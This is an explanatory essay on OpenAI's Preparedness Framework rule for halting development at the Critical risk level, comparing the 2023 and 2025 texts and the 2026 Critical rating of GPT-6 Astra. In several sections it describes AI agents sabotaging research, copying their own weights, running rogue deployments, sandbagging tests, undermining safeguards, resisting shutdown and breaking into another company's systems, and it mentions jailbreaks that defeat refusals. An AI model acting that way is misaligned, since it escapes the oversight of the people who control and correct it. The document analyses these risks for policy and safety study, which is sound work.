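# OpenAI's rule on halting development at the Critical risk level: the 2023 text, the 2025 revision and the first test

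## The Preparedness Framework and the purpose of a level that stops development

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for measuring dangerous capabilities in its AI models and deciding what safeguards each model needs. OpenAI published a beta version on 18 December 2023 and version 2 on 15 April 2025. Both versions set levels of dangerous capability, with the main requirements at the upper two, High and Critical. OpenAI may not release a model at the High level until it has adequate safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its use and limiting who has access. The Critical level also restricts further development, even of a model that OpenAI does not intend to release. In September 2026 OpenAI placed a model at Critical for the first time, classifying GPT-6 Astra at that level for its ability to find and exploit flaws in computer systems.

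OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2 of the policy, covers only severe harms, meaning those that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Its three tracked categories of capability are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). The beta version (OpenAI, 2023) tracked four: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

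Other frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, have similar policies. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and companies began to publish their own versions that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write such policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve that have been published. Anthropic calls its version a Responsible Scaling Policy. In an October 2023 update for the UK AI Safety Summit, OpenAI (2023) explained that it avoided that name because a model's capabilities can jump without any great increase in scale, for instance through better algorithms.

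### If-then commitments

These policies are built from if-then commitments. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, the developer must have protective measures Y in place, and will delay release or development if it needs time to prepare them.

In the paper's extended example, the capability that triggers the commitment, the "tripwire", is the ability to coach a malicious person through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. This person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. The model reaches the tripwire if its advice would give that person a substantial chance of success, for instance above 10 percent. The developer may then offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only where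 terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should neither release the model nor keep it, which in practice probably means pausing development when the first warning signs appear.

The commitment appeals partly because people who disagree about the danger can all accept it. It promises protection to those who expect the capability soon, and those who never expect it can assume the promise will require little beyond testing. Its weakness is enforcement. The Carnegie Endowment paper warns that voluntary promises will not stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities in the long run, and it argues that regulation should back those promises.

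The required responses vary in how much they burden the developer. At most levels in these policies, the developer must add safeguards before the next step, usually release, and may keep working on the model in the meantime. If Amazon's safeguards cannot manage the risk, for example, it will not deploy the model until it has better ones. Other policies include a level at which development itself must pause or stop. Meta uses the words "do not release" for its high threshold and "stop development" for its critical one. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, must restrict deployment if it cannot adequately protect a model against misuse by customers, and must pause work on the model's capabilities if it cannot adequately secure the model. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies and for halting development in eight. OpenAI's policy has both.

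Levels that stop development and levels that stop only release are more alike than they sound, because a stop normally lasts only until adequate safeguards exist. A company that has safeguards ready when its model reaches the level may hardly need to stop at all. If the safeguards are late, a rule about development makes the company wait for them before making the model more capable, which a rule about release alone does not.

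### Why a policy may restrict an unreleased model

The simplest reason to halt development is that a model can be stolen before its release. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who holds the weights can undo that training, so a thief gets the capability without the protection. METR gives this as a reason to halt development, saying that further training is hazardous when a model is gaining dangerous capabilities and the company cannot yet keep its weights safe. The worry is older than any of the policies. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), seven companies, including OpenAI, promised in July 2023 to invest in cybersecurity and "insider threat safeguards" to protect unreleased weights.

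An insider may be able to do harm just by using the model, without stealing anything. OpenAI runs its capability tests on versions of its models that almost never refuse on safety grounds, so an employee with access to one would not have to get past the refusals that a customer meets. OpenAI therefore wrote in version 2 that its approach to Critical capabilities must withstand malicious actors both inside and outside the company.

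The model may also act harmfully without any malicious person directing it. Companies now use AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, for much of their own research. The essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* describes how such agents could sabotage research or copy their own weights out of the company's computers. Testing just before release would come too late, because the misbehaviour could happen during training or internal use. The essay compares AI development with research on dangerous pathogens and with nuclear technology, where governments require strong security long before anyone deploys the result. METR adds that a model might behave well under observation while pursuing aims of its own, and that developers may be able to detect and correct this only while they are still training it.

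Some of this was speculative in 2023 but is much less so now. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to information about how they monitored them. METR assessed whether AI agents inside the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but could not have made one robust against serious attempts to shut it down. The companies could redact non-public information and could have left the exercise without an announcement, and METR says it held back some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend. It stands by its conclusion, and it expected the robustness of possible rogue deployments to grow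 substantially within months.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concludes from such cases that a model with advanced cyber capabilities could cause harm without a malicious user, and that this danger applies to internal development as much as to release.

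Before the beta version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that approved the release of models above a certain capability but did not consider whether to train them.

### How tests lead to duties

Developers use capability evaluations to learn whether a model is near a tripwire. These evaluations test what the model can do, or help a person do, in a dangerous field. For the weapons example, the ideal experiment would give determined novices a model and basic equipment, ask them to make and release the weapon, and compare them with a group who had no model. Since nobody can run that experiment, researchers can set laboratory tasks that pose the same difficulties with harmless material, or record novices consulting a human expert and turn the conversations into questions for a model. Most often they use quick sets of questions that are easier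 than the real task. Failing these is good evidence that a model cannot do the real task, but passing is much weaker evidence that it can, so a high score tends to lead to more testing.

Test results can understate or overstate a model's ability. Testers may miss an ability that better prompts, extra training or additional tools would bring out, or a model may do well only because it memorised similar problems. The Carnegie Endowment paper describes a buffer to guard against missed abilities, in which the developer acts when tests suggest that the model is near the tripwire, without waiting for proof that it has reached it.

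Under version 2, OpenAI begins with automated tests, or "scalable evaluations". For each test, it sets in advance a score that indicates the model may have crossed a threshold. "Deep dives" can follow, such as laboratory studies, assessments by outside evaluators, or attempts by specialists to draw out dangerous behaviour. OpenAI tests each model at its highest settings and with the best available supporting software, but treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. The final decision on the model's level is a judgment based on all the available evidence, not only the scores.

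The timing of tests matters as much as their quality for a rule that halts development, because a company won't stop work over a capability it hasn't measured. In the beta, OpenAI committed to running evaluations before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute (roughly, the computing power behind a model, adjusted for better algorithms) more than doubled. Version 2 also provides for testing during development but gives OpenAI more discretion over when to test. Its detailed rules start from planned deployments, including some agents for internal use only. If OpenAI forecasts severe risk before release, it will select a suitable checkpoint, a saved copy of the model partway through development, and apply the framework to it.

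OpenAI's duties depend on the capability level it determines a model has reached. Version 2 defines High capabilities as those that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, for example by making known kinds of cyberattack much easier to carry out on a large scale. OpenAI must apply suitable security controls while it develops a model with these capabilities and have effective safeguards against misuse before release. Critical capabilities bring a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent", and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The beta based its limits on a model's score after OpenAI had applied protective measures, but it also used the High level to limit release and the Critical level to limit development.

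### Who decides

In both versions, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal body with members from across OpenAI, reviews the test results and safeguards and recommends what to do. "OpenAI Leadership", defined in both versions as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision. Version 2 expressly allows them to accept whatever risk remains after safeguards. The board of directors oversees these decisions and can reverse them or order a different course. Version 2 gives much of this oversight to the board's Safety and Security Committee.

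Both texts state that leadership can decide without SAG's participation, so SAG cannot "filibuster" a decision by withholding its view. SAG is also not independent of the leadership it advises, which appoints its members, usually for a year at a time, and its chair. The chair makes any final decisions within the group. The beta called for consulting the board on these appointments, but the corresponding passage of version 2 does not.

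Both versions also steer SAG toward measures that disrupt the company's work as little as safety allows. In the beta, OpenAI described a pause in deployment or development as "the last resort (but potentially necessary) option". As with other decisions, SAG recommends changes to the framework and leadership decides whether to make them. The chief executive therefore has the final say on whether a model's development must stop and on the wording of the rule that requires it, unless the board steps in.

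### Timeline

- 21 July 2023: Seven AI companies, including OpenAI, made voluntary commitments on safety, security and trust at the White House.
- 18 December 2023: OpenAI published the beta, partly to meet those commitments. It allowed further development only of models that scored High or below after protective measures.
- 15 April 2025: OpenAI published version 2, which calls for a halt at Critical until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.
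- 7 August 2026: In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which it had not yet released.
- 1 September 2026: OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity.
- 3 September 2026: OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describing it as the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed.

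## The December 2023 rule: only models at High or below may be developed further

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) contains three "safety baselines": one on securing models against theft, one on release and one on further development. The rule on development takes up five sentences under the heading "Restricting development". OpenAI could keep improving a model that reached the Critical level only if protective measures, or mitigations, kept its score at High or below. The beta does not use the word "halt", which OpenAI used in version 2. It refers to models that OpenAI could not develop further, to when OpenAI would "not continue", and to pausing as a last resort.

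### The five sentences

Under the December 2023 rule, OpenAI could develop a model further only if its post-mitigation score, the risk level it gets with mitigations in place, was High or below. A Critical score in any one category, such as persuasion, was enough to stop development, even if the model scored Low in all the others. In a footnote, OpenAI defined development as "the spectrum of activities to enhance the technology", which is broad enough to cover later fine-tuning as well as the first long training run. It defined deployment as release for "external impact". Read literally, these definitions did not cover keeping a Critical model and using it inside the company without improving it. OpenAI also did not promise to delete such a model.

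OpenAI then restated the cap in a slightly different form, as a duty with a deadline. The duty begins when a model reaches Critical pre-mitigation risk (its score without protections) in any category, or when OpenAI forecasts that it will. OpenAI committed to having enough mitigations in place by the time the model reaches Critical to bring the overall score back to High or below. Development has to stop only if the mitigations are late or don't work. In the parallel passage on release, OpenAI promised outright that it would "not continue with deployment" until the mitigations existed. The duty on development lacks those words, although similar ones appear in a worked example at the end of the document.

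The next sentence exempts "safety-enhancing development". Some exemption is unavoidable, because safety training is one of the main ways to lower a model's score, and a complete ban would leave the model stuck at Critical. But this work is hard to distinguish from other development. Training a model to follow instructions more closely, for example, makes it easier to control and also more useful for almost any task. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warned about this overlap in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* (2023), three days after the beta came out.

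OpenAI added that it would continue work on a model's capabilities only if it could "reasonably assure" itself, through the framework's own decision process, that this was safe. This condition would apply even if a model scored High with its mitigations but staff had some other reason for alarm. It is also much looser than the limit based on scores, since OpenAI would be satisfying itself and gave no measure of what is reasonable. Zvi thought that a catch-all like this could cover a lot if the company honoured its spirit, but wrote that people fool themselves easily in the moment and that the most important decision should not rest on such vague wording.

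The last sentence deals with a model that acts on its own. For a model with Critical pre-mitigation risk, OpenAI would need "dependable evidence" that the model was aligned well enough not to start Critical-level tasks unless explicitly told to. Mitigations cannot remove this requirement, because it depends on the pre-mitigation score. It does not address misuse, since a model that launched a cyberattack only on request would satisfy it. OpenAI did not explain what would make the evidence dependable, or state that development must stop without it. A later review of the 2025 revision, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls the sentence "very frustrating" for much the same reason. Taken literally, the requirement would be nearly enough for safety, but OpenAI gave no way to tell whether a model met it and no target level of assurance.

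### How OpenAI would produce the two scores

The cap depends entirely on a model's post-mitigation score. OpenAI planned to run the same evaluations on versions of a model with and without safety measures, and to use the two scores for different duties. For the pre-mitigation score, testers would use the base model with prompts tailored to the task, as well as versions fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse, all without mitigations. For the post-mitigation score, they would repeat the tests with the safety measures in place. In both rounds, they would look for the worst case they knew how to produce.

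| Subject | Score that counts | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Security against theft | Pre-mitigation | Harden security by the time a model reaches High |
| Release | Post-mitigation | Deploy only at Medium or below |
| Further development | Post-mitigation | Develop further only at High or below, apart from safety work |
| Alignment | Pre-mitigation | At Critical, have dependable evidence that the model does not start Critical-level tasks uninstructed |

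A sample scorecard in the beta, with invented ratings, shows model autonomy falling from Medium to Low after mitigations. Before them, the model can buy server space with the help of extensive supporting software and complete some freelance jobs with assistance. After them, it can do neither. Zvi wondered what mitigation could have this effect without better supporting software being able to undo it. In the same sample, persuasion falls from Medium to Low because the model's political arguments lose their persuasive force. Zvi objected that if the model had only learned to refuse political requests, it could still persuade people of many other dangerous things.

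In practice, refusals probably accounted for much of the difference between the versions OpenAI tested. In its December 2024 system card for o1 (the safety report published with the model), OpenAI described the pre-mitigation model as an unreleased one "not trained with safety refusals" and used only for worst-case testing.

Training a model to refuse lowers its post-mitigation score without removing the ability. Suppose a model can write a working attack on an unknown software flaw, and OpenAI trains it to decline. It produces no attack in the post-mitigation tests, so its score falls. But a thief who copies the weights can undo that training, and the score would then understate what the stolen model can do.

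Safeguards usually work when someone asks a dangerous question directly, but an ordinary user may be able to get round them without stealing anything, by using jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals. For that reason *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the scoring method "totally inadequate". That is a little harsh, because in the beta OpenAI told testers to look for the worst known case on the mitigated model too. Testers who did this properly should have found some jailbreaks, but they would still have missed any that they had not thought of or had no time to try.

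Other mitigations can greatly reduce the danger without changing the score. OpenAI counted compartmentalisation, restricting a model to trusted users and alerting the partners who distribute it as mitigations, along with refusals and removing dangerous material from the training data. Limiting who can use a model doesn't change how it answers test questions, yet in the passage on release, OpenAI named restriction to trusted parties as a potentially effective way to get a model back to Medium. Rerunning the tests would not have shown the effect of that restriction. Someone would have had to judge how much it reduced the risk and adjust the level by hand, and the beta contains no method for doing so.

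OpenAI also addressed model theft. It based its security baseline on the pre-mitigation score, so a model trained to refuse harmful requests would need the same protection as one without that training. OpenAI listed measures that this protection "might require", such as limiting access to a named set of people and running the model only in restricted environments, but it did not specify which attackers these measures should withstand.

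*OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: Praise and Recommendations*, a January 2024 post by Akash on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts this with Anthropic's commitments for models at its "ASL-3" safety level. Under those commitments, non-state attackers should be unlikely to succeed in stealing the weights, and states should be able to steal them only at significant expense. Akash wanted OpenAI to be able to keep states out before it developed any Critical model. Under the beta, weak security would not have changed the results of the post-mitigation tests, so it would not by itself have triggered the cap on development.

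OpenAI abandoned the method in April 2025, calling it a "flawed approach" to rerun capability tests on the safeguarded model.

### The beta's own example: Critical in six months

The beta ends with two example scenarios. In one, OpenAI's Preparedness team, which runs the tests, discovers a much more effective way to prompt the company's models. The team uses the technique to revise its estimates of how capability grows with scale, and now projects that cybersecurity risk will reach Critical within six months, once a new model finishes training. It puts the forecast in its report and asks for the fast track, a procedure for urgent cases.

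If SAG accepts the evidence and the chief executive agrees, two baselines apply. OpenAI must "not continue with the training and development of that model" until it has mitigations that will keep the post-mitigation risk at High or below, and it must secure the model against everyone who would newly want to steal it. Before OpenAI may carry out the development that would take the model to Critical, SAG must consult the relevant teams and agree on a set of mitigations, and the chief executive must approve them without being overruled by the board. The Preparedness team must also test both the worst-case model without mitigations and the model with them each month, and conclude that the mitigations are sufficient for a score of High. An outside audit must confirm this conclusion, "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found".

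It is unclear when training stops in this scenario. As the baseline is worded, OpenAI would stop as soon as it accepted the forecast, up to six months early. But at the end of the scenario, the audit holds back only development that would take the model to Critical, which suggests that training could continue until then. The later stop fits the main passage better, since that passage gives OpenAI until the model reaches Critical to get its mitigations ready. The two readings could differ by months of work on the company's most advanced model.

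The monthly tests also can't confirm that the mitigations would work on a Critical model. Until the model reaches Critical, it scores High or lower even without mitigations, so the mitigated version will score High or lower whether or not the mitigations work. OpenAI would have to test them on a Critical model, which it is not yet supposed to have built, or extrapolate from weaker models. Extrapolation may be the best available option, but it provides much weaker evidence than the confirmation the scenario seems to describe.

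OpenAI's example leaves out other difficulties. Nobody in it asks for dependable evidence of alignment, although the model is heading for Critical pre-mitigation risk. The mitigations work and development resumes, so the example doesn't show what OpenAI would do if they failed. The six months of warning are also generous. A better prompting technique makes existing models more capable immediately, so its discovery might have revealed that OpenAI already had a Critical model. The deadline for mitigations would then have passed before anyone knew about it, and the cap would have applied at once.

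The outside audit in the scenario reflects a general promise in the beta that independent third parties would audit the scorecard evaluations and mitigations. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI ignored that promise.

### The first outside readings

Zach Stein-Perlman posted a summary, *OpenAI: Preparedness framework* (2023), on the forum LessWrong the day OpenAI published the beta. He described the rule correctly: if a model scores Critical after mitigations, OpenAI stops developing it until further mitigations bring it down to High.

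TechFinitive's *OpenAI's Preparedness Framework means board can veto CEO Sam Altman* left out the "post-mitigation" condition. It reported that OpenAI would not develop models scoring Critical on any front, which makes the rule sound absolute. OpenAI's own one-line version of the cap, printed on the o1 scorecard (OpenAI, 2024) and repeated the next month in the *o3-mini System Card*, is easy to misread in the same way. A reader has to know what "post-mitigation" means to see that a model with Critical abilities may still be developed further.

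Stein-Perlman thought it was a good day for AI safety, and approved of a company publicly committing in advance to tie its development decisions to test results. Stein-Perlman had one mild worry about the levels, that the thresholds felt "kinda high", and gave the Critical level for cybersecurity as the example. The next day, Stein-Perlman withdrew most of the praise in an added note, which said that the thresholds were far too high, that a system might well kill everyone without reaching Critical in any category, and that this would be a fatal flaw. Zvi also judged the Critical thresholds too high, but found the framework as a whole better than expected.

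The wording of the cybersecurity level partly supports them. Read literally, one criterion for Critical requires a model to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in all software projects, so a model that could break into most of the world's software would not meet it. That model might still qualify under another criterion, the ability to plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

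OpenAI's reason for choosing the threshold is better evidence for the complaint. In the beta, OpenAI wrote that the ability to exploit all software "would lead to catastrophe from unilateral actors", meaning people acting alone. It therefore set the limit on development at a point where it already expected catastrophe if the wrong person obtained the model. The beta has no buffer below the threshold, so the rule depends on OpenAI's forecasts. OpenAI conceded that its thresholds were speculative and said it would keep refining them.

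Zvi had a more basic objection to the timing. If OpenAI stops only once a model reaches the Critical level, it has already made a model that is dangerous to have around at all. In the model autonomy category, for instance, a model can qualify as Critical by being able to escape the company's current security. Zvi pointed out that by the time OpenAI measures that ability, it should worry that the model has already escaped. Zvi wanted OpenAI to stop whenever further development might take a model to Critical before mitigations, and to consider deleting any model that got there by accident.

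The forecast trigger partly addresses this, because a credible forecast that a model will cross the line would require OpenAI to prepare before it does. But OpenAI would be preparing to cross the line safely. Zvi wanted a ban on building any model whose unprotected abilities are Critical, which the beta does not include.

Zvi objected to the cap itself, writing "No no no no no!" He argued that OpenAI should not count its mitigations at the highest level of risk unless they operate continuously, because nobody knows that the training process is safe. He would have accepted only two responses to a model at that level. OpenAI could reduce the model's abilities until it was securely at High even without protections or, at a minimum, isolate it and stop training.

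The beta's scoring method makes this objection stronger than Zvi claimed. To measure pre-mitigation risk, OpenAI has to run a version of the model with no protections, and in some cases fine-tune it for misuse. A model that scored Critical before mitigations and High after them would satisfy the cap, but OpenAI would have had to run the unprotected Critical version to get the first score. Safety would then depend on how well OpenAI guarded that version, which the post-mitigation score does not measure.

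Zvi's stricter rule also has a drawback. The beta lets OpenAI proceed if its safety work is good enough, but if mitigations did not count, OpenAI could not keep improving a Critical model however well it had isolated and monitored it, even for defensive work such as finding flaws for software makers to fix. Which rule is better depends largely on whether mitigations at this level can be trusted, and in 2023 nobody had tried any on a Critical model. In a post on the 2025 revision, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi still stood by essentially everything in the 2023 analysis.

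Akash accepted that mitigations could count and asked which ones would be enough. The words "sufficient mitigations" could fit a lax approach or a strict one. OpenAI could fine-tune a dangerous model until PhD students could no longer jailbreak it into giving them designs for a biological weapon, or it could stop until researchers understood far better how its models work and had strong evidence that this one was extremely unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Akash asked OpenAI to give examples of safeguards that would suffice or admit that it did not yet know of any. Akash argued that OpenAI should at least rule out training a model against the test questions until the model stopped failing them.

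## What a model must be able to do to count as Critical, in 2023 and in 2025

OpenAI's limit on development applies only to a model that meets its definition of Critical. The 2023 beta had nine conditions in four categories, and meeting any one of them made a model Critical. Version 2, from 2025, has six conditions in three categories. Only one of the changes makes a halt easier to trigger.

| Ability | Critical in December 2023 | Critical in April 2025 | Effect on the halt |
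|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting unknown software flaws | Flaws of every severity in all software projects, without human help | Flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems, without human help | Easier to trigger |
| Planning and carrying out novel cyberattacks | Against hardened targets, given only a general goal | Same | None |
| Helping an expert create a highly dangerous new threat | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear | Biological or chemical | Harder |
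| Helping anyone at all create a known threat | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear | Not Critical | Harder |
| Completing the full engineering or synthesis cycle with tools but no human | Any regulated or novel threat of the four kinds | Biological threats only | Harder |
| Persuasion | Convincing almost anyone to act against their natural interest | Not in the framework | Removed |
| Replication | Surviving and copying itself profitably in the outside world with minimal instruction | Research category, with no levels | Removed |
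| Escape | Copying itself out past the company's current security | No separate condition | Harder |
| AI research | Doing it fully autonomously, such as by finding a twofold gain in compute efficiency | A superhuman research agent, or progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months | Harder |

In version 2, OpenAI explained why it moved or dropped whole categories, but not why it reworded particular conditions. Its change log mentions neither the new cybersecurity wording nor the removal of the condition on known threats. Zvi warned readers that the log was incomplete.

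### Five criteria for tracking a capability

OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria, which it based partly on Meta's framework:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could be large enough to meet the framework's definition of severe harm.
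- Net new: without frontier AI, nobody could cause the same harm at that scale or cost, or with so little skill, using the tools of about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can prevent it once the process has begun.

An area that fails any of these may become a "research category", which OpenAI studies but does not divide into High and Critical levels. No test result in such an area can trigger a halt unless OpenAI first changes the framework or the model also qualifies as Critical in a tracked category.

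In the beta, which had a broader aim, OpenAI described its four categories as the minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision, and its sample scorecard had an extra row for "unknown unknowns". OpenAI removed that row in version 2. Zvi thought this was a serious loss, because a company should allow for dangers it has not yet identified. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes the deletion, arguing that the category never made sense and that OpenAI had ignored it. The deletion made little difference to the halt, since the beta never defined Critical for an unknown danger.

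Measurability is the more contentious requirement. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of version 2, describes the tracked categories as areas with "mature evaluations". Requiring a test makes some sense, because without one neither staff nor outsiders can easily tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, but a risk is no smaller because nobody can measure it. Zvi wanted OpenAI to define High and Critical for the research categories too, and to rely on qualitative judgment until it had tests. This would have been a smaller change than it sounds, because OpenAI already relies partly on such judgment in the tracked categories.

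### Cybersecurity

A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a software flaw that the software's maintainers don't yet know about. Under the 2023 beta, a model had to be able to develop such exploits "across all software projects". Version 2, from 2025, requires them in "many hardened real-world critical systems", where "hardened" means specially protected against attack. A model that could break all software could also break many critical systems, so any model that met the 2023 condition would meet the 2025 one, but not necessarily the other way round.

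The new wording is also easier to apply, because nobody can test a model against all software, but results on a sample of well-defended systems can support a claim about "many" of them. OpenAI doesn't say how many that means. When it rated Astra Critical in September 2026, it wrote that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems", which closely follows the 2025 wording. Showing that Astra met the 2023 version of this condition would have been much harder.

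The cybersecurity thresholds changed more than Zvi suggested when he called them "reworded but essentially unchanged". They are still demanding, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says that the Critical one "sounds extremely high".

OpenAI did not make the same change in its rationale for the threshold. In version 2, it still refers to exploits "for all software", although it now writes that these "could" lead to catastrophe, rather than "would" as in the beta.

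The second condition, on carrying out novel attacks given only a general goal, is the same in both versions. It doesn't require the model to find flaws of every severity or in many systems, so a model could count as Critical by carrying out novel attacks even if most of its attempts fail. In August 2026, OpenAI quoted both conditions as still in force.

Zvi also worried about how quickly a model might go from High to Critical. Under version 2, a model is High if it can automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" flaws. Critical differs largely in degree, with better-defended targets and more original attacks. The worry was reasonable, since OpenAI first deployed a model that it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and had a Critical one by September.

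### Biology, chemistry and nuclear weapons

Version 2 keeps two of the beta's three conditions in this area, in narrower form. A model is still Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI's example is still a threat comparable to a new agent in "Class A" of the US Centers for Disease Control, meaning one with high mortality that spreads easily. A model is also Critical if, once connected to equipment, it can complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle without a human. The beta applied this second condition to all four kinds of threat, but version 2 applies it only to biological ones, so automated production of a chemical weapon no longer meets it.

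OpenAI also says it will prioritize biological tests, because biological threats are potentially more severe, and will use their results as indicators for the whole category. A model unusually strong only in chemistry might therefore reach Critical without the main tests showing it.

Version 2 dropped the condition about a model that could help "anyone" create a known threat. The closest condition in version 2 is at the High level, which covers meaningful help to novices with a basic technical background. A model that could give the same help to people with no training would also count only as High. OpenAI gave no specific reason for the change, but it fits the new definition of Critical, which covers unprecedented threats. Under that definition, giving many more people access to a known weapon increases an existing danger and so belongs at High.

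This is defensible for ordinary misuse, because untrained people mostly get access to a model when OpenAI releases it, and OpenAI must still have safeguards before releasing a High model. It is harder to defend for theft, because a thief could pass the model on to anyone. Under the beta, OpenAI would have had to reduce the risk before developing such a model further, whereas under version 2 it can keep training the model as long as its security meets the High standard.

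Every change to the Critical definition made it a weaker trigger for a halt. Zvi, however, wrote that OpenAI had strengthened the biological and chemical thresholds and that the definitions made more sense. They may well be clearer.

Nuclear and radiological threats became a research category, mainly because OpenAI cannot study them properly. Much of the knowledge needed to build a working nuclear weapon is classified, and the material and equipment are hard to get. OpenAI did not argue that the harm would be small. If a model has nuclear or radiological abilities, OpenAI's listed response is to heighten safeguards and consider further action in consultation with the US government. Zvi accepted the change as sensible prioritisation, since biology seemed by far the biggest of the four threats.

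### Persuasion

In the beta, a model counted as Critical for persuasion if its content could convince almost anyone to act on a belief "that goes against their natural interest". OpenAI called this a superhuman threat and a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states. Version 2 does not list persuasion, even as a research category.

OpenAI's reasons were that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as standards and laws on labelling AI-generated content, and that persuasion does not fit the criteria for severe harm. It said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

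The removal of persuasion drew more public criticism than most of the other changes. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quoted Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, who thought it was a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. Courtney Radsch of the Brookings Institution argued that persuasion could be especially dangerous to children and to people in authoritarian states. A safety researcher who asked not to be named defended OpenAI, saying that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and less clearly defined than help with a weapon or a cyberattack. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also supports the removal but remains somewhat worried about manipulation and deception.

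OpenAI did not say which criterion persuasion fails. At the Critical level it can hardly fail on novelty, since a superhuman persuader did not exist in 2021, or on severity, since a weapon for controlling nation-states would surely be severe. That leaves measurability, which the anonymous researcher's point supports, and the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. Zvi settled on this last requirement and saw some merit in it, because a company need not prepare in the same way for harm that people can notice and correct. But a sufficiently persuasive model could talk people out of correcting the harm.

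Zvi's objection is weak when applied to a model that writes good campaign leaflets, but strong when applied to the model described in the beta's Critical level. OpenAI could have kept that level and left everyday political influence to its usage policies. That would have required a way to test whether a model had reached the level, which may be why OpenAI dropped it.

The policies that replaced the category mostly concern what customers do with OpenAI's products, so they are a poor substitute for a limit on development. OpenAI had also recognised a danger inside the company. Two of the sample tests in the beta measured whether a model could persuade OpenAI employees to run code with a hidden backdoor, or to copy the model's weights to a new location.

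### Replication, escape and long-range autonomy

The 2023 beta's "model autonomy" category combined a model's ability to survive on its own, escape and do AI research. In 2025, OpenAI kept only AI research as a tracked category and split the rest into two research categories. "Autonomous replication and adaptation" includes acquiring resources and resisting shutdown, and "long-range autonomy" is the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction.

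OpenAI's reason was that its threat models for these abilities, meaning its accounts of how they would lead to severe harm, were not yet mature enough. Zvi disagreed strongly and cited RepliBench, a new set of tests whose results suggested that models were already close to replicating autonomously. If so, OpenAI had removed the trigger just as models were approaching it.

Replication seems to fit the last of the five criteria better than most candidates do. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it may have no way to recall copies that pay for their own servers elsewhere. OpenAI made nearly the same point in the beta, writing that a model able to replicate or escape would be very difficult to control. It has not disowned that view, and its case against tracking the ability depends on how well anyone can describe and measure the danger.

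OpenAI's listed responses to dangerous replication abilities and long-range autonomy do not include a halt. For replication, OpenAI would convert the area into a tracked category. It would then have to define a Critical level before a halt could apply, even though it would already have the model. For long-range autonomy, OpenAI would require a report on safeguards against misalignment if the model is also High or Critical in a tracked category, and would decide later how the ability should affect its governance.

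The 2025 cybersecurity category partly covers escape. Zvi noted that a model able to get past the company's security would still count there, and OpenAI names its own infrastructure among the systems that a Critical model might hack. But the 2023 condition was broader because it covered any model that could escape "under current prevailing security", so a model of modest ability would have met it if OpenAI's defences were poor. A model could escape through a careless configuration, or by persuading an employee to help, without being capable of a novel attack on a hardened target.

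The other two research categories are new, and they affect whether OpenAI can trust its ratings and safeguards. "Sandbagging" means doing worse on a test than in real use, which could hide that a model is Critical. OpenAI responds by finding testing methods that overcome it or by assuming a cautious upper limit on what the model can do. "Undermining safeguards" covers deception and sabotage of protective measures. If a High or Critical model shows this ability or tendency, OpenAI requires the model's safeguards to withstand it, but the behaviour does not by itself make a model Critical.

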